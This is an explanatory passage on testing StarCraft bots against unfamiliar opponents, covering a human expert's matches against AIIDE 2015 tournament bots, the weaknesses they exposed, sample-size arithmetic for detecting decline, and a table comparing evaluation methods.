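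People who know they are facing a bot can search for its weaknesses in far fewer games. After the 2015 tournament, the AIIDE organisers invited Djem5, one of the best Protoss players outside Korea, to play three of the bots. Djem5 beat tscmoo, the tournament winner, 3–0, and ZZZKBot and UAlbertaBot 2–0 each.

The scores mostly reflect Djem5's skill, but the games also revealed particular faults in the bots. In the first and second games against ZZZKBot, Djem5 detected its usual rush with an early scout and stopped it with cannons. Against tscmoo, Djem5 noticed that the fixed defences were at the second base, ran past them and killed the workers in the main base.

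In the third game between tscmoo and Djem5, the bot's combat simulator predicted that its Hydralisks would lose to Djem5's army. The Hydralisks fled in different directions, which made the bot's army much easier to beat. The same simulator had worked well in most tournament games. Seven games against one expert thus explained some failures that thousands of games between bots had not.

After the first game of the match, the organiser forgot to copy tscmoo's saved results, so the bot had no record of its loss and tried the same opening again. The second game therefore did not test whether it could learn from a defeat. The AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition report adds that bots built for a long tournament may try risky openings that they would avoid in a short match.

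According to the same report, some bots could beat amateurs on a public ladder, but the humans could win most games after playing the same bot once or twice. The order of the results therefore matters as much as the total. A tester should freeze the agent, tell the players what it is, pay them for winning and record whether they improve. ROA-Star's matches against professionals came close to this, but 20 games per player are too few to measure a moderate decline. An agent that won seven of its first ten games and four of its last ten might not have declined, because a drop at least that large would occur about one time in eight even if its true win rate stayed at 55%. With 50 games in each half, a drop from 70% to 40% would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time.

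The table compares the tests by the three kinds of unfamiliar opponent.

| Test | Strategy absent from training or design | Opponent that adapts over repeated games | Opponent that searches for a weakness in a frozen agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full round robin | Only if an entrant uses it | Yes, if bots save results and meet often | No |
| Older reference bots | Rarely, since authors know them | Only if the old bots can learn | No |
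| Published source code | Sometimes, at the next tournament | Yes, through rival authors | Yes, if someone makes the effort |
| Undisclosed maps | No, but they expose memorised play | No | No, but they make memorised attacks harder |
| Continuous ladder | Common strategies, but seldom rare ones | Only if opponents can recognise the agent and meet it again | Rarely |
| Held-out strategies | Yes, if the testers thought of them | No | No |
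| Worst-case win rate | Only for the opponents included | Only if those opponents adapt | Only if they include a new exploiter |
| Newly trained exploiter | Yes, including strategies nobody thought of | Partly, since it adapts during training | Yes, but a failed search proves little |
| Repeated play by informed people | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the games they have time to play |
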